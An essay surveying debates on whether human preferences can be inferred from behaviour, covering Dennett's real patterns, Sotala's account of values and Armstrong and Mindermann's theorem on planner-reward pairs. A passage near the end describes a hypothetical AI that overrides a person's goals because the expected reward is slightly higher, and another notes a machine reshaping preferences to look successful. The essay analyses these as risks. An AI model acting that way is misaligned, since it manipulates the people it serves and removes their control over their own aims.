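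He imagines a worker's first day at a factory. Alice, who monitors the machines, says the Big Machine is "flooping" again and whacks it. This happens a few times a day. The new worker gradually notices that when the machine is flooping, it usually makes a certain noise, usually has a loose belt, and usually has a gear out of place. None of these signs is completely reliable, and in some cases even Alice couldn't say whether the machine is flooping. Still, the worker now more or less knows what flooping is without having seen a definition.

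A learner could pick up "wanting" in the same way, starting with clear examples of people who want to take a walk, braid their hair or be accepted, and eventually forming a general concept. Byrnes writes, for example, that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. Some cases would be unclear, and an ordinary person asked about somebody's motives in those cases would reply, "what exactly do you mean?" Byrnes sees no reason to expect a mathematical definition that gets rid of these cases, though he understands why people writing a specification for an AI would hope for one.

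He thinks an alien could learn the concept too, from the same labelled examples plus plenty of unlabelled videos of humans. The alien would need to model the world roughly as we do, but it wouldn't need motives or biases like ours. Its concept would overlap with ours in cases far from the unclear ones. This contradicts Armstrong's prediction that aliens would misread our motives however much information they had, unless "information" excludes labels. Another commenter pointed out that we learn to read animals once we get used to their tells. The essay *varieties of doom* also describes growing support for the hypothesis that different AI models above a certain size learn similar features to represent their data. If that is right, a learner unlike us might well arrive at similar concepts, although today's models learn largely from material that humans produced.

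Byrnes compared motivation to the concept of a doorknob. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, even if the category is imprecise, whereas goals are interpretations we impose on agents. He argued that someone who knew every physical fact about the universe could still give two very different and equally valid accounts of a person's goals. Byrnes answered that Armstrong's theorem is about fitting people to a model of an agent pursuing a utility function, and that there is no best way to do this because people don't fit the model. Armstrong pointed out that the theorem covers any agent pursuing a reward function, however irrational. Byrnes accepted the correction but thought his argument still stood.

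Armstrong's contrast between doorknobs and goals seems hasty. Flooping, like a goal, isn't an object, but Alice can still be wrong about whether the machine is doing it. Nothing in physics requires us to group doorknobs together, so that concept also depends on people's examples. Once examples have established what "wanting" means, whether Ana wants a walk depends mostly on Ana. An observer who insists that everyone is perfectly rational may not contradict any physical fact, but is no longer using the concept people learned from those examples.

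On the other hand, the examples clearly bring in human judgement. Somebody has to decide whether the homeowner who turns her dial to 26 is an example of wanting 26 degrees or of wanting 20, or is too unclear to include, and that decision is a normative assumption. Byrnes remarks that the more labelled examples there are, the less it matters how the learner generalises, and that with astronomically many the learner needs only a lookup table. Human judgement would then settle every case. With ten examples, much depends on how the learner generalises, and an alien might agree with us about every walk and every braid but still conclude that the homeowner wants 26 degrees.

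Armstrong's and Byrnes's positions are close in practice. In a follow-up post, *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong adds that people don't interpret each other identically, so some uncertainty about the normal human interpretation will always remain. This looks a lot like Byrnes's concept with unclear edges. They still disagree about whether the shared concept describes the person or only our way of looking at people, but an engineer building a helpful machine would have to collect much the same labels either way.

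The argument is less useful for finding out what machines want, because all of Byrnes's examples are human. A language model can write "I want to do X" because a user asked it to play a character. We have no agreed central examples of machines that want things, so most of the interesting machines are unclear cases.

### Patterns that anyone could bet on

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a more exact test of whether something imprecise is real. He had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which one critic dismissed as useful fictions and another thought obviously real. Dennett answers that some abstract objects deserve to be taken seriously because they help us represent real forces, as centres of gravity do. "Dennett's lost sock center" (the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost) is defined just as precisely but doesn't help us do this.

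His main example is a picture ten dots high and ninety dots wide, in which every row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Together the rows make five black squares, a pattern he calls *bar code*. Suppose we flip some of the dots at random and then want to transmit the picture. We can send it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or we can send the rule together with a record of the exceptions. If a proportion q of the dots are wrong, an efficient record takes about

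900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

That comes to 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are, so a short rule and the record together can still take fewer than 900 bits. If half are wrong, the record alone takes all 900 bits and the rule saves nothing.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore exist without anybody noticing it. We see the bars at once because our eyes are good at detecting edges, but we would probably miss them if we saw the same data as a string of hexadecimal digits. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that we can't.

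Dennett applies this to wanting using the Game of Life, where nothing about the cells is hidden. In principle, the cells could form a computer that plays chess against itself. One observer might predict the next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Another, who realised that the cells were playing chess, could work out White's best move. The second observer would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. But the second method takes far less computation, and that advantage doesn't come from the observer's imagination.

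Dennett, who invented the intentional stance, thinks that how well it works is an objective fact, and calls his position "mild realism". Readers often take him to believe instead that we merely project beliefs and desires onto things. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his position, begins by attributing to him the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, which sounds more like Armstrong's view. Dennett contrasts his position with that of the philosopher Richard Rorty, who holds that the pattern we see when we attribute beliefs and desires exists only in the observer. Dennett objects that this leaves no difference between everyday psychology and astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but although people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has done so by betting on them.

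He also argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. Suppose a restaurant in New York and another in Tokyo both put up a sign reading "Free Lunch". Knowing what passers-by will believe when they read the sign helps us predict the crowds more than knowing the colour of the lettering. This partly answers Ohmura and colleagues, who complain that the intentional stance reveals no causal mechanism, because we can learn that changing people's beliefs changes what they do long before we know how this happens in their brains.

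Observers still have some choice about which pattern to use. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using the plain bar-code rule and allows for many errors, while Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise. Brown is right more often but has to work much harder. Both make money, so both patterns are real. Now suppose they interpret a woman called Ella, and agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not about every detail. They sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither can find a way to improve their predictions. Dennett thinks that no deeper fact would then make one of them right about what Ella really believes. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, but Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed because Jones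 and Brown would make different predictions.

In a footnote, Dennett mentions two people who agree about everything a machine will do but attribute different programs to it, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks the question of which program it is really running has no answer. The two explanations of the homeowner's dial are a similar case, and if her behaviour is all we have, Dennett seems to agree with Armstrong about it. Dennett is still a realist about the large part of the pattern on which competent interpreters agree.

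In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) objects that neither compression nor successful prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set can be described as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. How much a pattern compresses the data depends on that remainder, which has its own causes. For example, measurements of sea level around the globe contain an ellipsoid caused by the Earth's rotation, along with smaller variations caused by tides, winds and other factors. If those other causes were strong enough, the ellipsoid would no longer give the shortest description, even though the Earth's rotation had not changed. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

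That would make realism about preferences true but trivial, because a lectern's wish to stay put might then be as real as Ella's wishes. But McAllister assumes that a real pattern must correspond to a particular structure in the world that causes it, and Dennett doesn't. One of Dennett's pictures is so noisy that the bars have vanished, and he doubts that it still contains the pattern, although he made it with the same program as the others. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to infer a hidden mechanism from compressed behaviour.

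### Opening the black box

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. Dennett suspects that language makes our desires seem more precise than they are. It would be absurd for a waiter to ask a diner who ordered baked beans, "How many?", but we constantly have to put our desires into words that are more specific than anything we wanted beforehand. Researchers who ask people for exact rankings may therefore create some of the precision they find.

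Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also looks inside the agent, but for something less tidy than sentences. Sotala wanted a definition of human values for AI systems that are supposed to learn them, and objects that the standard theory treats preferences as black boxes, which turn a situation into a choice for reasons nobody needs to know. This ignores several things that matter:

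- People have internal conflicts. In a test called Less Is More, children point at one of two trays and get the treats from the *other* one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, despite understanding the rule. It would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.
- Wanting and liking are distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other.
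- Values change, and a black box gives no clue as to how they will develop.
- New situations require reasons. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. The change presumably seemed sensible because it cost landowners little and made air travel possible, but nobody could work that out just from knowing that people had preferred unlimited ownership.

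Sotala's own definition starts from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes reward from *value*. The value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on, given how it will act. For the homeowner on a winter evening, standing at the front door has a high value even though it isn't warm there, because the warm room is just behind it. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but organisms can't observe that directly, so they evolved to find some things, such as food, rewarding and others, such as injury, unpleasant. Sotala suggests that the brain then groups situations that lead to similar rewards under a single concept, and records the concept's value at least partly as *affect*, a good or bad feeling. Human values, on this definition, are concepts that abstract over situations in which we previously received rewards, and which we therefore come to value for their own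 sake.

Affect seems to behave as this account requires. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but they start to want them when short of salt, even before tasting them in that state. Someone who fears snakes may begin to avoid zoos, and then any situation that could lead to a zoo invitation, much as a learning program passes the value of one state back to the states before it. Sotala also finds a parallel in DeepMind's Atari-playing program. Its internal representation of Space Invaders put screens of similar value close together even if they looked different, and separated similar-looking screens whose values differed. These findings fit the account but don't really test it, and Sotala admits that the account is too unspecific to make new predictions.

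If Sotala is right, there could be evidence about the homeowner beyond how she sets her dial. She may dislike the thought of a room at 26 degrees and like only the thought of being warm soon. In that case, 26 degrees isn't one of her values, and her mistake is about how heating works. Or she may crave the extra heat without enjoying it. Sotala focuses on liking, based on the intuition that wanting something without liking it is closer to a compulsion, and calls this a preliminary conjecture. The intuition is reasonable, but it is another normative assumption, because neuroscientists can discover that she has both processes but not which of them a helpful machine should serve.

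The definition also doesn't guarantee a consistent ordering. Sotala, borrowing from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, describes people who feel that abortion is wrong when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman, and who go back and forth until one side feels right. If the losing intuitions then weaken, the order in which people face their dilemmas could change the values they end up with, so there may be no single final set for a machine to discover. Sotala suggests that an AI might nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided that their current values allow it. This would need great care, since a machine that can shape the preferences it serves could look successful just by making them easier to satisfy.

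Sotala acknowledges other gaps. The account doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and it wouldn't have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian moral judgements. The brain may also contain several learning systems that interact.

### Machines that are not built like brains

We would have to restate Sotala's definition without the biology before applying it to a machine. The Atari program has rewards, estimates of value, and representations organised by value, so it arguably has a primitive version of what the definition requires. A thermostat has none of these. Language models are harder to classify because learning to predict text involves no reward from the world, and later reinforcement learning changes the network's weights without necessarily creating a part that estimates future reward. To apply the definition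 to a language model, somebody would have to identify internal states that do for the model what affect does for people.

To establish that a state inside a model is a preference, researchers would need to alter the state and show that the model's choices change as predicted, including in situations they hadn't used to find it. A correlation between the state and the choices wouldn't be enough, because a probe can extract information that a model never uses. Researchers would also want the state to vary sensibly with circumstances, as a rat's appetite for salt does.

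They would then have to decide whether affect matters because of how it feels or because of what it does. If the feeling is essential, a machine without feelings has no values in Sotala's sense, however persistently it pursues something. That might be the right answer for someone concerned with the machine's welfare. But the people overseeing the machine need to know what it will pursue, so they should look for its counterpart to wanting, whether or not it likes anything.

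## Whether behaviour and simplicity can single out one set of preferences

Byrnes's learner acquires the concept of wanting from examples that somebody has labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot infer people's preferences by watching what they do and accepting the simplest explanation that fits, even if the observer can already predict everything they will do. This method would be more convenient than labelling examples, and it is roughly how scientists choose between theories.

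### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann start with an environment that has no rewards, only situations, actions and a rule for what happens next. A person follows a deterministic policy π, and every reward function R takes values between −1 and 1. A *planner* p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it represents all the person's rationality and bias. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a biased one often returns a worse policy. If p(R) = π, the *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy. An observer who knows π completely has to pick the right pair from the compatible ones.

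Suppose the homeowner sets her alarm every evening for six the next morning, then turns it off when it rings and stays in bed. In each of the two situations, evening and morning, she has an "early" action (set the alarm, or get up) and a "late" one (leave the alarm off, or stay in bed). Her policy is to take the early action in the evening and the late action in the morning. Most people would say she wants to get up early but gives in to the comfort of a warm bed.

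Theorem 1 in the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but the theorem means that the homeowner's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. The behaviour hardly restricts the planner either, since any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

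Suppose there are only three possible reward functions, on which she wants to be early, wants to be late, or wants nothing. There are four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each reward function, exactly 16 of the 64 produce her actual policy. So someone who starts out thinking that all 64 planners are equally likely, whatever she wants, will learn nothing about her reward function from observing her full policy.

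To learn more, the observer has to treat some planners or reward functions as more likely than others, which requires a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation.

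Such assumptions are easy to miss in ordinary engineering. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a 2019 post by Armstrong, describes programmers who train a network to detect clickbait. Clickbait is roughly what people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to see, so the programmers judge what readers want each time they label an example. They make more of these judgements when they correct the network's odd results, though they may think they are only debugging.

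### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine takes over the homeowner's alarm and can tip her out of bed, and that each early action is worth 1 to her and each late one −1. If the machine acts early both times, it scores 2, the best possible. But if she actually has the opposite reward function, the same actions score −2, when acting late both times would have scored 2. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible score and the actual one. Here it is 4, the largest it can be.

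Copying her isn't safe either, because one of the compatible reward functions gives −1 to everything she does and 1 to everything she doesn't do. On that reward function, the copying machine also has a regret of 4. The machine can limit its regret by tossing a coin in each situation. Its average score is then 0 on any of these reward functions, and its regret is 2.

No policy can guarantee less than half the maximum. For any policy π that the helper follows,

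max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

To see why, take the reward function R with the biggest gap, G, between the values of its best and worst policies. The helper's regret under R is how far its policy's value falls below the best value. Because the worst policy under R is the best under −R, the helper's regret under −R is how far that same value is above the worst. The two regrets add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more.

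Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to helpers who see only the behaviour of a person who may be irrational. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that a bad guess is likely, but a helper needs some view about which planners people have to conclude that a bad guess is unlikely.

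### Looking for the simplest pair

A result like Theorem 1 isn't unusual. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, and we choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore give the observer a preference for simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. They construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy and give no useful information about the person. The table compares these with the ordinary reading of the homeowner and its negation.

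| Pair | What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading, (p, R) | To be up early | Picks the best action in the evening, but stays in bed in the morning whatever the rewards |
| Indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows π whatever the rewards |
| Greedy planner, (p_g, R_π) | To set the alarm in the evening and stay in bed in the morning | Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
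| Anti-greedy planner, (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing either of those things | Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Negation of the ordinary reading, (−p, −R) | To sleep late | Picks the worst action in the evening, but stays in bed in the morning whatever the rewards |

The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, much like the utility function that Shah used to show that any behaviour maximises something. In the evening it gives 1 to setting the alarm and 0 to leaving it off, so the greedy planner sets the alarm. Under −R_π these values are −1 and 0, and the anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest value, also sets the alarm. In general, the negative of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Negating both the planner and the reward function therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, because −p(−R) = p(R).

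The simplicity argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a few more lines of code. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few more lines. For the indifferent planner, the program only has to attach a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore it.
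3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's policy takes a billion bits and that each conversion adds at most 100. Every compatible pair then takes at least a billion minus 100 bits, and the degenerate ones take at most a billion plus 100. Negating a pair also adds few bits, since it only requires two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to choose between someone who wants R and someone who wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

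Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Requiring only the reward function to be simple would still allow a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible, and requiring only the planner to be simple would still allow the greedy planner, which just searches for a maximum. Requiring the two to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not a mixture of them, such as one that treats a homeowner as indifferent in the evening and greedy in the morning.

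Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. The indifferent planner takes hardly any longer than the policy. The greedy planner seems slow because it runs the policy again for every action it considers. But if it can read the reward function's source code, it can detect that the code only checks for agreement with π, and then run π once. They sketch a proof that the result still holds when planners can do this.

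### What is proved, and what rests on a "reasonable" language

Theorem 1, the regret bound and the compatibility of the degenerate pairs are proved without qualification. The simplicity results depend on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies between languages. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the ordinary reading of the homeowner and every other pair takes a million characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negation, never lengthens the shortest program by more than c. They prove that in a c-reasonable language, the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most c longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair, and the shortest programs for any pair and its negation differ in length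 by at most c.

Nobody has proved that any particular language is c-reasonable for a small c, but it is hard to doubt that ordinary languages are, since they can find a maximum with a short loop. What counts as a reasonable language in general is an old open problem.

A further claim is only a conjecture. To show that a learner would pick a degenerate pair over a sensible one, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be considerably *more* complicated. They offer three arguments:

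- A sensible pair has to specify people's biases in detail. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changes how much people will pay for something. The pair has to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- Judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people shown a famous puzzle about gambles disagree about the rational answer and sometimes change their minds. Choosing one sensible pair therefore adds information that isn't in the policy.
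- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that turns behaviour into preferences for a very long time without finding one.

None of these arguments is decisive. The sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The shortest program for the homeowner's behaviour would then contain her goal and her weakness as parts, and the degenerate pairs, which are built from her behaviour, would be slightly longer. Nothing Armstrong and Mindermann prove rules this out.

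Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can also differ greatly in probability. Under Solomonoff's simplicity prior, a pair whose description is "slightly longer", say by ten bits, is about a thousand times less probable.

Still, the shortest program for a human being's behaviour is very unlikely to divide neatly into what we would call a goal and what we would call a weakness, because brains evolved without any need to keep the two apart. The conjecture seems likely to me mainly for this reason, not because biases are complicated. The result about negation doesn't need the conjecture. R might be a few bits shorter or longer than −R, but which one is shorter depends on whether it is easier to write a program in the language that maximises a reward or one that minimises a cost, and that has nothing to do with the homeowner.

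Reviewers for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised some of these problems with an earlier draft. One objected that the no-free-lunch theorem (the result that no method works without assumptions) was already in Everitt's work. This reviewer also wanted an upper limit on the constant and a justification for assuming that facts about bias are complicated even for someone who knows the policy. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found the assumption convincing but still saw little novelty in the theorem, and advised them to emphasise simplicity instead. The final version credits Everitt and colleagues with the bound and labels the claim about sensible pairs a conjecture. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims with few facts behind them and included no experiment involving people. That criticism is fair for the conjecture,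 which is about humans, but doesn't affect the theorems, which hold for any policy.

### Would the same argument sink physics?

One could construct degenerate theories of physics in the same way. For example, one could split the complete history of the universe into initial conditions consisting of an empty void and a single law, "then everything happens exactly as it did". This theory is hardly longer than the history itself, yet physicists seem to use Occam's razor successfully.

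Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that we use theories of physics and theories of preference differently. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations predict it will go. Both theories give the same predictions, so no observation could distinguish them, and it doesn't matter which one an engineer believes. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also predict the same behaviour for ever, but an AI that acts on one may do very different things from an AI that acts on the other.

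A commenter on the post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. One could call drinking coffee a mistake, because the person would rather not need it to wake up, or call avoiding heroin a mistake, because someone who tried it would behave as though they wanted more. With a suitable account of irrationality, either interpretation fits all of the person's behaviour, but only the second would lead a helpful machine to supply heroin.

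This answer is mostly right, but physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The degenerate theory is useless for that, even to someone who knows the whole history of the universe. The helper's question, what the homeowner would do if she had no weakness, is of the same kind. Physicists can often create the situation they are asking about, for example by dropping a ball in a vacuum. But nobody can test how the homeowner would act without her weakness until they have decided which part of her is the weakness.

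### Older ambiguities and newer results

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour doesn't determine rewards. In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two reasons. The first, which is harmless, is that the scale and origin of a reward function are arbitrary, like those of a utility function. The more serious reason is that the observer may have seen the agent in too few environments, just as nobody has seen the thermostat choose between 17 and 26 degrees. An observer can resolve this second ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is worse because it persists even then. Watching the homeowner in a hundred bedrooms would give us more behaviour to split, but we could still split it in all the same ways.

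Most researchers avoid this problem by choosing the planner in advance. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a *behavioural model* as a function from reward functions to policies, which is what a planner is. It then asks which reward functions lead to the same policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers this question for the three most common models. In the first, the agent is optimal. In the second, called *Boltzmann-rational*, the agent chooses by the same kind of formula as MacDermott and colleagues' model mouse, so it makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose more reward. In the third, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

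With any of these planners, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but it may not be harmless in a new one. Skalse and Abate also found that a slightly wrong assumption in the planner, about how much the agent discounts the future or how its actions affect the world, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because, as they point out, no simple model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right.

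*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) recovers rewards from people who are far from optimal, which might seem to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. It considers several demonstrators who share one true reward function. For each demonstrator, somebody declares an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and under certain conditions the set shrinks to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour.

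The declared limits largely determine which reward functions we can discard. Suppose the homeowner has a housemate who sets an alarm and gets up every day, and somebody declares that the housemate falls at most one point short of the best score. If early actions are worth 1 and late ones −1, the housemate falls zero points short. If the values are reversed, the housemate falls four points short, so we can discard that reward function. But if somebody had declared the same limit for a housemate who never sets an alarm and always sleeps late, we would have discarded the first reward function instead. A limit on how badly someone is doing is a claim about their planner, which we can't infer from their behaviour. Even with correct limits, a reward function that gives everything the same value always passes, so Kim and colleagues add further rules to exclude it.

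*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning what to do. If we assume only that a learner's average regret approaches zero over time, then in general we can infer only which action it likes best in each situation. If we assume instead that the learner is Boltzmann-rational, we can bound the error in the inferred rewards, and the bound depends on how often the learner visits each situation. This assumption is awkward for humans, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action.

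Armstrong and Mindermann also made their observer's task easier by assuming that it knows the agent's whole policy. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour alone, assuming that the agent uses a model of the world to guide its actions. A real observer is therefore uncertain about what the agent would do as well as what it wants.

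Inferring rewards can still be useful in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Like the economists whose methods the paper compares with this work, the researchers could assume that people choose more or less rationally. That assumption is sensible for commuters but less so for the homeowner. Economists usually explain apparently random choices by supposing that the person saw something the economist didn't, so they would take the mornings she stayed in bed as evidence that she had good reasons to stay there.

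### A person or a description of a person

A commenter called Veedrac made a different objection to Armstrong in August 2019. Veedrac's example was a chess program that calculates the value of each position and picks the move with the highest value. A second program reverses the sign of every value and picks the lowest, which in Armstrong's terms replaces (p, R) with (−p, −R). Suppose this second program runs on a computer that stores signs the other way round, so that the bit that normally marks a negative number marks a positive one. Exactly the same wires are then active as when the first program runs on a normal computer. Veedrac argued that if the same wires can be both rational and perversely anti-rational, the difference is only in our description of the machine.

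Veedrac concluded that the theorem concerns the simplicity of descriptions, so it leaves open whether a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes is simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes with perverse incompetence. Going downhill on a height map is about as complicated as going uphill on the same map with its heights reversed, but a system that goes down an actual mountain can be much simpler than one that goes up an actual inverted mountain. Veedrac suggested that misery may likewise differ intrinsically from happiness, regardless of which one we label with a minus sign.

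Armstrong replied that saying an agent has a certain reward is itself an interpretation, and that the two interpretations are almost equally complex. He said we would still have to work out what the symbols in a person's head refer to, and that simplicity alone wouldn't tell us. In the longer exchange under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. We can represent hotter things by larger numbers or by smaller ones, and simplicity gives us no reason to choose, yet some things really are hotter than others. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer wouldn't describe humans as having any specific preferences, but that this didn't bother him much, since people can use their own empathy to define what they want. Veedrac then asked whether this would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience.

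Veedrac is right that a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward is only notation, as long as the two stay together. But the point of learning a reward function is usually to discard the human planner and give the reward to a machine with a better planner. A machine that receives −R and maximises it will do the opposite of what the person wanted.

The analogy with temperature supports Armstrong's position as well as Veedrac's. We can tell which end of an unlabelled thermometer is hot by holding it over a flame, because we already know that flames are hot. We could similarly use facts about pain and pleasure to work out the sign of someone's reward function. But these are not facts about the person's policy, and somebody still has to decide that a helper should aim for pleasure. Veedrac regards this as ordinary knowledge about conscious states that a programmer could put in,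 not an unlearnable assumption. Even so, relying on it is different from learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. Veedrac also admitted having no explanation of why evolution would have made creatures avoid intrinsically bad states.

### Knowing the whole program

An observer could perhaps learn more by reading the program that produces people's behaviour than by watching the behaviour alone. Armstrong discusses a very simple program in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent has two buttons, left and right, and keeps pressing the left one. Whenever somebody else presses a third button, the agent switches sides. An observer who knows these rules knows the agent's entire algorithm.

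Armstrong gives three natural accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the left button, in which case the third button works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the right one, in which case the third button frees it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or it may be fully rational throughout, and the third button changes which of the two it enjoys. A reader objected that biology would show what a real creature wants, for instance if pressing the right button damaged its chances of survival and reproduction. But this holds only if creatures want what is good for their reproduction, which is clearly false of humans.

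Choosing the wrong account could be dangerous if the AI can press the third button itself. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can override a person by making them pursue a new goal of the AI's choosing. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the person would then truly want the new goal. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 50. Giving them a very easy new goal yields 100 if they come to want it, and 49.9 if they don't, because the new behaviour barely interferes with the old goal. The expected reward from overriding them is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9 = 50.4, so an AI that maximises expected reward will do it.

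The agent with the buttons has almost no internal structure, and a richer program might reveal more about its preferences. Another appendix describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She holds a full house, which beats everything Bob could have except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is trying to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens.

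Looking at her program could help us decide. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. The first looks like a program for someone who wants money, and the second like a program for someone who wants Bob. So Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the inside of a program can provide evidence not found in behaviour. But this evidence depends on variables such as "chance of winning" meaning what their names suggest. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, and labelling them requires the same kind of judgement as labelling behaviour.

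### How many assumptions are enough?

Some commenters on Armstrong's post accepted that assumptions are necessary but doubted that this was a serious problem. One said that he had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. That seemed enough to rule out any reward function under which he wanted to be stabbed. He proposed collecting many such examples and searching for a simple planner and a simple reward function that together predict what people do, where the reward function on its own also favours what they do.

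Armstrong replied that any particular bad reward function is easy to reject, but there are a great many of them, and many are simpler than the right one. By the time we had added enough examples to exclude them all, we would have written the right one by hand. Another reader pointed out that the assumptions could also be wrong. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a learner that assumes people are good at getting what they want will infer that they want that future.

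This disagreement is about how much information the missing assumptions require, so an experiment could address it, unlike Theorem 1, which no observation could overturn. Researchers could give a learner extensive records of human behaviour and a limited number of human judgements about which actions were mistakes. They could then test it on unfamiliar kinds of case, including cases from other cultures, and measure how its errors fall as the number of judgements grows. If a few hundred judgements were enough, the commenter would be right that the missing assumptions require little information. If every new kind of case needed its own judgements, Armstrong would be right that people were really supplying the answer. Settling the conjecture about simplicity would take a mathematical result. A short program that turns policies into sensible pairs would refute it, but failure to find one is only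 weak evidence for it.

Today's language models are good at guessing what people want, but this doesn't settle either question, because their training text is full of sentences such as "she meant to get up at six but overslept", in which the writer has already separated the goal from the weakness.

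## Whether the choices of language models fit a stable utility function

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to people who behave perfectly consistently. A more basic question about language models is whether their choices are consistent enough for any utility function to fit them. If they are, the models have preferences on the strict consistent-choice view, whatever is going on inside them. Researchers can test a model far more thoroughly than a person, because they can ask it the same question twenty times without boredom or memory of earlier answers affecting the results.

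### Fitting utilities to forced choices

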